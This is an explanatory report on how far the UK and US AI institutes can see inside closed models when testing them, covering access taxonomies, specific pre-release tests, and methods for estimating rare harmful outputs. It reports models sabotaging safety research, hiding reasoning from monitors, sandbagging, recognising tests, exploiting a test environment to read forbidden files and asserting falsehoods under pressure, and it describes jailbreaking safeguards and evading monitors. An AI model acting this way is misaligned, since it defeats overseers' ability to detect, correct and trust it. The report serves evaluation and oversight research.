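# Government AI institutes' access to model internals, and the limit it sets on interpretability in outside testing

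## Who the government testers are, and what access to a model means

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test the most capable AI models, often before the developers release them. They mostly send a model prompts and tasks and study its responses. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain or predict a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. It needs access to the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the answer, which outsiders normally cannot see when a developer keeps its model closed.

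### The two institutes

The British government founded the UK institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. It also complained that most evaluations of advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where no outsider could verify the results. The institute was to provide an independent check, but it would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe", or be responsible for decisions to release a model.

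The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more weight on national security, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its staff test how far models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, and how well developers' safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. They also study autonomy (whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it) and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developer intended).

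The US institute dates from the same year. It began as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the reference site EA Crux Project. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Its remit is narrower than the British one. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* commits the center to addressing "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list does not include the alignment of American models. It covers backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model switch to covert behaviour,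 but only in the systems of foreign adversaries.

Both institutes depend on developers' goodwill. NIST describes its arrangements with developers as voluntary agreements, and the UK institute has worked by cooperation from the start. This has allowed a good deal of testing. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the institutes get only the access that developers agree to give them.

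The American body is also in some disarray. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, found that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and ran on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. The center still issues draft guidance for public comment, according to NIST's news list. But that guidance covers how to evaluate a model, not what evaluations have found, so much of what follows relies on British evidence.

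### One prompt, step by step

What a tester can learn about a model depends on which parts of its computation she can see. Suppose she tests whether a model can answer a hard virology question by giving it three answers to choose from, A, B and C, of which C is correct.

The software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens. Each layer multiplies the lists by fixed numbers, called the model's weights, mixes in information from the other tokens, and passes new lists to the next layer. The weights are set in training and are the same for every prompt. Anyone with a copy of them can run, study and alter the model. The lists that the layers compute are called activations. They differ from prompt to prompt, and in ordinary use the software discards them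 once the answer is finished.

At the top of the stack, the model converts the last list into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits. A standard formula turns the score *z* of each token *i* into a probability:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The log-probability is the logarithm of *p*ᵢ. If the scores for A, B and C are 0, 2 and 1, and every other token has a negligible probability, the probabilities are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the log-probabilities are about −2.41, −0.41 and −1.41. The software then picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole computation for the next token. Many current models write a long chain of thought this way before they answer.

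A tester who sees only the text will most likely get a "B" and mark the model wrong. If she wants to know how often it would have picked C, she has to ask again and again, and needs about 800 repetitions to pin the figure down to within three percentage points either way. A tester who can read log-probabilities has the figure after one run. (With a model that reasons at length first the saving is smaller, since the odds at the final token depend on whatever reasoning came before it.)

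The tester can also compute gradients, which ordinary use of a model never produces. These are the rates at which a chosen number, such as the log-probability of C, would rise or fall with very small changes to each weight or activation. Developers train models by repeatedly computing gradients and using them to make small adjustments to the weights. An auditor can use gradients to find which parts of the model an answer depended on, or to search efficiently for a prompt that breaks a safeguard.

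### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Auditors have borrowed their vocabulary for all this from software security. The most detailed version is that of Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access the tester can query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, but sees nothing computed inside. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals or a limited means of changing the model. With white-box access the tester can read and alter the activations, compute gradients and train the model however she likes. Applied to the virology question, the scheme looks like this:

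| Step | Black-box tester | Grey-box tester | White-box tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt goes in | Writes it | Writes it | Writes it |
| Layers compute activations | Sees nothing | May read some, if the developer offers them | Reads and changes them |
| Last layer gives scores and log-probabilities | Sees nothing | Reads them | Reads and changes them |
| Text comes out | Reads it | Reads it, and can change how the software picks tokens | Same as grey-box |
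| Gradients | None | None in view, though a fine-tuning service uses them behind the scenes | Computes them for any quantity |

A helpful-only model is a version of a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A tester who receives one has black-box access, because she sees only text. People often misplace particular kinds of access in this scheme, and this is the one they misplace most often. If the filters on inputs and outputs are switched off as well, she can measure far more of what the model is able to do. Developers have good reason to guard such a model, since a malicious evaluator could use it to help plan a cyberattack. But how dangerous a form of access would be in the wrong hands is separate from how far it reaches into the model, so a company can share a sensitive model without giving any access to its internals.

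Fine-tuning, or further training on examples the tester chooses, is an intermediate form of access. When a developer offers it through an interface, the tester uploads examples and can then query the altered model. The gradients stay on the developer's servers, so Charnock and colleagues class this as grey-box access. They reserve the white-box label for fine-tuning in which the tester also writes the loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise.

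In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute asked for a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and access to a fine-tuning interface. Under the 2026 taxonomy, two of these are black-box access and one is grey-box. The list is sensible for its stated purpose of measuring the upper limit of what a model can do, but it does not include access to activations, so it would not allow interpretability work.

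A tester can do white-box work without holding the weights. The developer can run the tester's experiments on its own servers and send back the results, or invite the tester to work on its premises. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this "de facto white-box" access, meaning the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. The distinction matters because developers' greatest worry about letting outsiders in is theft of the weights. Open-weight models don't raise this worry, because anyone can download them. The US institute has assessed several, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from China, and can examine their internals without anyone's permission. The models it can study most deeply are therefore largely foreign.

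The line between grey-box and white-box access is not settled, particularly for activations. Casper and colleagues name "inner neuron activations" among the things a grey-box tester might see. Yet in the same paper's summary of which techniques each kind of access allows, interpretability and fine-tuning start only at de facto white-box access. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues, with Casper among them, moved fine-tuning on custom data into the grey-box category. They also put observing activations there, but left changing them in the white-box category. Someone who reads that a tester had "grey-box access" therefore cannot tell whether the tester saw any activations, and would do better to ask for a list of what the tester could see and do.

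Charnock and colleagues also define three access levels, each combining model access with the information and time a tester needs. They had in mind the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it.

- **AL1** is black-box access, including helpful-only versions and the chain of thought, with basic facts about the training data and safeguards and at least 20 business days to work. The authors take this to be the minimum under the Code.
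- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, and the responses of the safety filters, along with a detailed description of the developer's own evaluation methods. They consider it the state of the art, and "clearly within reach" of the leading companies.
- **AL3** adds full access to activations and gradients, training with a custom loss function, a breakdown of the training data, the developer's complete internal test reports, and more than 20 business days. They call it experimental; as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

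The taxonomy counts reading activations as grey-box access, but the AL2 package leaves it out, and activations appear only at AL3. A company could grant everything in AL2, and fairly describe that as the state of the art, while its testers remained unable to use any interpretability method that works on activations. The authors based the levels on what companies had publicly disclosed and expect to revise them, so this gap may close. For now, more access, in the sense policymakers are likely to use, does not necessarily let testers do any interpretability work.

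### Why the activations matter

Log-probabilities come from the end of the computation, so they show how much probability the model gave C but reveal little about why. Two models can give the same reply the same probability, one because it lacks the virology knowledge and the other because it has the knowledge but something later in the computation suppressed the answer. Any difference between them would be in the intermediate layers. Researchers need activations from those layers to use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as deception. Steering requires permission to write as well as read, because researchers change activations while the model runs to strengthen or weaken a concept. Casper and colleagues compare black-box auditing to judging software without being able to read or modify its source code. The comparison slightly overstates the white-box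 auditor's advantage, since source code is written for people to read and activations are not.

This matters more because there are two reasons to doubt that a model's behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour elsewhere.

Sandbagging is when a model hides its true capabilities during testing, for example by underperforming on purpose. In *Early lessons*, the UK institute raised a version of this worry: someone might manipulate a system so that it fails particular evaluation tasks, which would make its scores poor evidence of what it could do. A low score on the virology test might mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it is holding back. Testing a helpful-only version rules out refusal as an explanation, but it does not distinguish between these two. Sandbagging can make a tester miss a dangerous capability, which is the worst kind of error for someone whose job is to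 warn of them.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. It mostly undermines tests of conduct. If a model behaves well in a situation it recognises as staged, the tester learns only how it behaves when watched. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, raised this concern about the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model can be aware of a test and still do its best, and a developer could train a model to fail certain questions without the model recognising that it is being tested. But awareness makes selective sandbagging much easier, because a model that can tell a test from real use can hold back only during the test.

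Testers ask for the chain of thought because it sometimes reveals that a model has spotted a test or decided to fail one. But the chain of thought is text that the model produces, and it is not guaranteed to include either of these things. Interpretability is attractive because it might detect what the text leaves out.

In late November 2026 the UK institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The questions for both institutes are how much of the missing assurance could come from studying the models' internals, given the access that developers allow, and whether a government should act on such evidence when only the developer can produce it.

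## What access the UK and US institutes have had

Neither institute publishes a list of what developers have given it, so any account has to draw on the institutes' reports, the system cards that developers publish with their models, and the press. These sources leave gaps, but they show fairly clearly that the testers have mostly worked with text. Over two years developers grew more willing to hand over unfinished versions of a model, its written reasoning and details of its safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic also gave the UK institute some of the probabilities a model uses to generate its text. There is no publicly known case of either institute reading a closed model's activations.

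### What the UK institute asked for

In October 2024, after a year of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute set out what outside testers need. Its staff wanted a helpful-only model, safeguards that could be switched on and off, and a fine-tuning interface. They also wanted regular technical discussions, before and during a test, with the company employees who had the most experience evaluating the model. Those employees could explain which techniques brought out the model's abilities, what safeguards the company planned to launch with, and how the model had scored in internal tests, so that the institute could calibrate its own results. The institute's staff also raised the idea of guarantees that developers would not log the tests, since a developer that kept the questions could train on them, deliberately or not.

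The time available also limits what the institute can test. It sorted its tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If these turn up something surprising, the staff spend a further week or two on custom-built attacks and a closer look at individual successes and failures. Full expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, takes several weeks. A developer who hands over a model a week before launch therefore rules out the most thorough tests, however much access it gives in other respects. To get round this, the staff were considering doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" version of the model, but they admitted that nobody yet knew how to define when a proxy was similar enough.

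The list did not include weights or activations, and the UK institute (AISI) may have had few methods ready for using them. It published an introduction to its white-box research on its blog only in July 2025, almost nine months later.

### The joint tests of 2024

By February 2024, the UK institute had begun testing models before their release. In April it agreed with the US institute to test models jointly and share access to them. That summer it tested a near-final version of Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed the results to the US institute.

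Outsiders could only guess how deep that access went. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that it was as shallow as possible. Its reasons were that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access and that the company's model card described its techniques for getting past refusals as internal. The post raised the concern that testers with shallow access might fail to bring out a dangerous ability that users, with far more time, would eventually find. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safeguards down or off.

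The two institutes (both then named AI Safety Institute) ran their first big joint exercise that autumn, on an upgraded version of the same model. They write in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that they had the model for a "limited period" before release. The exercise covered four areas, including cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the safeguards. The full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) breaks down the American results by success rate, by the number of messages the model exchanged before submitting an answer, and by how long its tools took to run. To test the safeguards, the Americans had another language model grade the responses. A tester can get all of this from transcripts. The safeguards test also suggests that at least part of the work used the model with its protections in place.

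The second joint exercise, on OpenAI's o1, followed within weeks. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* again mentions a limited period of access. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, cyber, and software and AI development, and describes the tested model as "a version of" o1. OpenAI used the same phrase in its system card, which omits the institutes' results. The phrase does not specify how close the tested version was to the one released to the public.

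The institutes published both sets of findings after the models were already in use, so the public could not consider them before release. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report followed on 18 December. The companies may well have had the findings sooner, since the UK institute aims to report to developers before release.

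### More access to safeguards, 2025

In 2025 developers began to share more of the systems around their models. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved partway through development) and the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The US institute tested the model's cyber and biological capabilities. The UK institute tested these along with chemistry and autonomy, and received an early version of the safeguards.

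That September the UK institute and both companies described a longer collaboration on safeguards, which also involved the US institute. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of how the safeguards worked. For example, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers received prototypes of the company's safeguards and could attack and help refine them before they went live.

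This kind of in-depth access has little to do with interpretability. A red-teamer who knows how a filter decides what to block can look for what it will miss, but she learns nothing from it about what the model computes when it answers. When a government or a company announces "in-depth" access, it may mean only access to the product around the network. By July 2026, the UK institute also had a team attacking the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models, according to the UK AISI blog. That access is unusually privileged, but it too need not include the model's activations.

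The UK institute was meanwhile moving into alignment work. In November 2025 it published evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. By then Anthropic had started examining its models' internals as part of release testing. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to draw on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the parts of a network produce its behaviour. The card also includes evaluations by outside organisations that had access to the model before release.

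The following April, the AI Security Institute reported on how Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 behaved in settings where they could sabotage AI safety research. Mythos Preview carried on with sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. It was also much more likely to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its own chain of thought, which the institute could check only because it could read the chain of thought. Even so, the institute could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

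### Claude Mythos 5

The most detailed public account of a government test concerns Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the same model as Claude Fable 5, which is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic provides Mythos 5 without those safeguards to a small number of trusted partners. The UK institute tested both models, and Anthropic published the institute's conclusions verbatim.

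The institute tested the cyber capabilities of early checkpoints on simulated computer networks. Mythos 5 broke through a simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts. On a second network, with some basic defences, it reached step 21 of 23. It failed to complete a simulated industrial control system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) had reported in May that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed that system in three of ten attempts. Testers can learn a lot about such capabilities from outputs alone, because a completed break-in proves the ability, whatever went on inside the model. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, since the model may have been sandbagging or have run out of computing budget.

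The institute received the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber protections to test. Within a few hours, its staff had found a way to get the model to answer single questions about hacking. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several harmful steps in a row, but they could not reliably get it to finish a long task. The institute called these interim results from a "compressed testing window", and its work was still going on when Anthropic released the model. Fable's protections include a probe trained on that model, so the British testers were attacking an interpretability tool from the outside, with prompts.

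The alignment tests required more access, and the institute had the full chain of thought for all of them. It ran a pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5 as a research agent, as if inside an AI company, and watched whether it would undermine safety research. In some runs the institute prefilled the transcript, inserting earlier steps in which the model appeared to have already begun the sabotage. Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research without prefilling, but with it the model actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Where the inserted steps included reasoning, 69% of Mythos 5's continuations showed a mismatch between its reasoning and its output, which the institute took as a sign of covert behaviour. Opus 4.8 showed no such mismatch, but it continued the sabotage so rarely that the comparison rests on few cases.

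These figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether the model identified the scenario as a test. The institute had been working with Anthropic and others to make its scenarios more realistic. The methods relied on a non-public interface, supplied by Anthropic, that returned the probabilities Mythos 5 assigned to certain tokens in its output. This is grey-box access in the taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues, and it is the clearest example of a government having more than black-box access to a closed model.

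The research behind these methods had not yet appeared when Anthropic published the card, so exactly how the institute used the probabilities was not public. They would, however, help a tester detect small changes in the model's behavior. Suppose that at some point in a scenario the model has a 0.1% chance of remarking that the setup looks like a test, and that a more plausible file name would cut this to 0.05%. A tester who can only read text would need nearly 50,000 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference, but one who can read the probability of the telltale token at that point can compare the versions almost at once.

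Mythos 5 could often tell staged material from real material when asked, but it almost never brought the subject up by itself. It never mentioned the possibility of a test in the ordinary runs, and did so in only 1.3% of the prefilled ones. When the institute showed it pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an imitation, and asked which was which, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Mythos Preview scored 72%, and guessing would give 50%. The new methods barely helped on this measure.

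The institute acknowledged that it did not know whether a model can recognise a test and act on that knowledge without writing about it, though it noted some evidence that models can. It therefore could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use. Token probabilities don't resolve this, because they only describe what the model is about to write. Anthropic, which has access to the activations, checked them for unspoken awareness of being tested and reported its findings in the same card.

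The institute also measured monitorability, which is how easily an overseer could tell from a model's reasoning and actions that it was misbehaving. Its staff gave Mythos 5 an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete unnoticed, while another AI monitored it. Against a weak monitor, the model completed the side task more than 60% of the time. The monitor scored below 60% at telling sabotaged runs from honest ones (measured by AUROC, where 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect). A stronger monitor did much better but still missed some cases. The model could often do both tasks without any written reasoning, although its attacks then tended to be less subtle. In a separate test, the staff asked models to obey arbitrary rules in their chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word. A model that can do this could in principle leave incriminating thoughts out of its written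 reasoning. Mythos 5 succeeded 64% of the time, Mythos Preview 78% and Opus 4.8 30%.

The institute concluded from these results that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than Anthropic's other models. Anthropic agreed that it was harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but its own tests showed Mythos 5 to be as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. Anthropic suspected that the results differed because the tests used different tasks and monitors. The institute's figures on control over the chain of thought support Anthropic's view, since Mythos Preview followed the rules more often than Mythos 5. The remaining disagreement is about the sabotage tests, and readers cannot settle it from the card.

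Testing without internals can still be useful. The institute, which had no access to the activations, had earlier warned Anthropic that the prompt it used to measure a model's control over its chain of thought could understate that control. Anthropic switched to a prompt that the institute supplied, and Mythos 5 showed far more control than the old prompt had suggested.

The institute does not mention fine-tuning in its statements on Mythos 5, or make clear whether it received a helpful-only version, though both were on its 2024 list. Anthropic says it gives outside evaluators versions with and without harmlessness training, but does not say which evaluators get which. The institute also tried to study how the model behaves on impossible tasks, which can lead a model to cheat, but it drew no conclusions, partly for lack of time.

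In the table, "unclear" marks points on which the public record is too thin to say.

| Model or project | Testers | What the developer supplied | Sight of the model beyond its text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mid-2024 | UK | Near-final model | Unclear, probably none | Unclear |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, late 2024 | UK and US | Pre-release model | Unclear, probably none | "Limited period" |
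| o1, late 2024 | UK and US | "A version of" the model | Unclear, probably none | "Limited period" |
| o3, 2025 | UK and US | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; early safeguards for the UK | Unclear | Unclear |
| Safeguard work, reported September 2025 | UK and US | Safeguard prototypes, non-public tools, safeguard details | Unclear | Ongoing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | UK | Pre-release snapshot | Unclear | Unclear |
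| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | UK | Early and pre-release checkpoints, full chain of thought, launch safeguards | Probabilities of some tokens | About two days on safeguards before interim results; otherwise unclear |

The UK institute tested other leading models in 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It also kept testing Mythos 5 after its release, and in one case this had serious consequences for people who were not part of the test. In July, Anthropic reported Claude Opus 5's results on the institute's simulated networks.

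### The agreements behind the tests

The US institute tests models under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that it announced in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These newer agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release, and allow the institute to test models in classified settings.

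NIST's announcement says developers "frequently" give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, which meets one of the main requests the British made in 2024. This is still black-box access, and the announcement does not mention weights, activations, log-probabilities or fine-tuning. The center has completed more than 40 evaluations, but few are public, so the American record is much thinner than the British one even though it may cover more tests.

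The UK institute signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026, on the same day as NIST's announcement, it announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how society can withstand the effects of AI. The summaries of the two partnerships on the UK AISI blog do not specify what access to models the institute gets.

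If the institutes examined the internals of every model whose weights they held, lack of access alone would seem to explain why they have not done so with closed models. Their work on open-weight models gives mixed evidence. In 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that it trailed the leading American closed models at cyber tasks. Establishing this requires only running the model and scoring its output. It is unclear whether the US institute has ever studied the activations of an open-weight model. The UK institute has made some use of the access that open weights give. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but one that might not survive fine-tuning.

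### The model the UK did not get

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 showed the weakness of a voluntary arrangement. The Financial Times first reported that the UK institute had been unable to test the model before Anthropic released it to approved partners on 1 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, and it came only weeks after the institute's work on Opus 5.

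Some outside organisations did have access to Mythos 5.1. Comparable American organisations received it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic also says that an unnamed outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic gave no public reason for withholding the model from the UK institute. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Neither side disclosed whether the institute would get the model later.

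Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more often followed instructions to assert things it had judged to be false. The UK institute had reason to check this, having spent the spring measuring closely related behaviour in the model's predecessors. The UK and US institutes were to share access to models under an agreement of April 2024, but this evidently did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

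Interpretability work would be even more vulnerable to this kind of decision than ordinary testing is. A tester denied access before a release can still run her standard questions once the model is on sale. But if her method depends on an interface that one developer built for her, as the UK institute's realism methods did, she can't use it until the developer restores the interface, and any comparison across successive models will lack results for the one she missed.

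### How much the secrecy could be hiding

The detailed terms of most of these agreements are not public, so the claim that government testing is mostly black-box is inferred from the tests that the institutes and developers have chosen to describe. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in September 2026 organisations from both left and right called on the Trump administration to release its framework for AI security, which it had declined to publish.

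The inference is reasonable and fits what Charnock and colleagues found in companies' disclosures. Developers also have good reason to advertise generous access, which is why the Effective Altruism Forum post read silence as a sign of shallow access.

But the Mythos 5 case weakens the argument from silence. Anthropic did not advertise the UK institute's access to token probabilities. That access appears in a sub-point of the institute's own findings, on page 130 of a document of more than 300 pages, and only because the institute needed to explain how one of its methods worked. Other access of this kind could easily have gone unmentioned, and the public might not know if either institute had read a closed model's activations. The uncertainty is greatest for the US institute, which publishes little and can test in classified settings.

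## How much deeper access improves what testers find

Government testers have worked mostly with text. For some tasks, they would find more if developers let them look inside the model, but how much they gain depends on what they are looking for. When researchers plant a flaw in a model and set auditors to find it, auditors who only send prompts have often matched or beaten auditors who can read activations. Several of the gains from deeper access come from kinds of access that reveal little of the model's internals.

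### The argument of 2024 and a reply

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, when outside audits of the leading closed models were, as far as anyone knew, black-box. Their main argument was that although one bad answer proves a model can fail, finding none proves very little, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses will tend to miss backdoors and unusual jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). A developer who knows the testers' questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

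An auditor with white-box access can use gradient searches to find gibberish strings that make the model fail and that no person would think of typing. She can also try to cause failures by changing the model's activations directly, without going through a prompt. If the model withstands this, she has better reason to think it will withstand prompts nobody has tried.

A white-box auditor can also examine what information the model has. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user's opinions. A black-box tester would pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. A white-box auditor could train a probe on the model's internals to tell which kind of user the model was talking to. If the probe failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander to political views than any set of matching answers.

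This works in only one direction, though, because a successful probe shows the auditor that the model has the information, but not whether the model uses it. The probe will usually succeed, since a capable model will presumably register that a user has called herself a conservative. Much of the later trouble with interpretability tools comes from this gap between having information and using it.

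The paper also concedes that for language models some black-box attacks compete with white-box ones. Researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing an attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed ones. Outsiders can therefore get part of the benefit of gradients without the developer's help.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an auditor needs at least black-box access. They compare it mainly with access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's architecture. Two models with the same training data can behave differently, so none of these establishes how a particular model behaves, but an auditor can measure that directly by querying the model. A black-box test also works on any architecture, so the auditor need not rewrite it when the developer changes the design. It costs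 little, reveals few trade secrets, and lets the auditor test situations that have not yet come up in real use.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Cen and Alur rank access to the weights as strictly stronger than black-box access, and they accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. They suggest deciding how much more access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption. An auditor who presumes that a model complies with the rules has to find the evidence against it, and the developer gains by disclosing little. The developer has a reason to disclose more if the auditor presumes that the model does not comply. The two institutes, which test by invitation, are closer to presuming compliance.

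A model can sandbag, or behave well because it has recognised a test, so black-box results are no longer guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. Cen and Alur write that they are guaranteed to, and contrast AI systems with a firm's human recruiters, who could tell an auditor one thing and do another.

### A reply that comes once in 10,000 answers

Rare behaviour is where the value of deeper access is easiest to calculate. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain question once in every 10,000 answers. The chance that a tester sees it at least once in *n* tries is

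1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If a model gives a dangerous reply to a question about once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With 1,000 tries, which is generous for a single question, her chance is less than 10%. Yet if a million users ask the question, about a hundred of them will get the dangerous reply.

Such cases are common, at least in small open-weight models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five such models without a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the likeliest token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

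Log-probabilities let a tester replace 30,000 samples with a single pass through the model. She writes out the reply she is worried about, runs the model over it once, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The total is the logarithm of the chance that the model would give exactly that reply.

But this measures the probability of only the exact reply the tester thought to write down. If that reply is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one half on average, the whole reply has a probability of about one in a million. The model might still give some dangerous reply once in 10,000 answers, spread over a hundred or more wordings, and the tester would have measured about 1% of the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). As one alternative, they measure the probability of a revealing keyword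 at the point where it would appear, but this assumes an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

Jones and colleagues also study rare *prompts*. Most of the risk tends to come from the few prompts most likely to draw a bad reply, and they found that the highest probability of a bad reply in a batch of prompts rises predictably as the batch grows. From 900 prompts they could forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They needed only log-probabilities for most of this work. It is not public whether the UK institute could have used the token probabilities it had for Mythos 5 to score whole replies.

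The method of Angell and colleagues does not require the tester to guess the wording. They steer the model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, sample replies from that version, and then correct for the steering by weighting each harmful reply by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the steered model)

Suppose the steered version gives harmful replies one time in ten and the original one time in 10,000. In 500 samples from the steered version, the tester sees about 50 harmful replies. If each has a weight of 0.001, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original's rate of 0.0001. In the paper's experiments, this method matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. It requires access to log-probabilities and permission to change activations, although fine-tuning or prompting could also produce the unsafe version,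 according to the paper. A tester with log-probabilities and a fine-tuning interface might therefore be able to do something similar with grey-box access.

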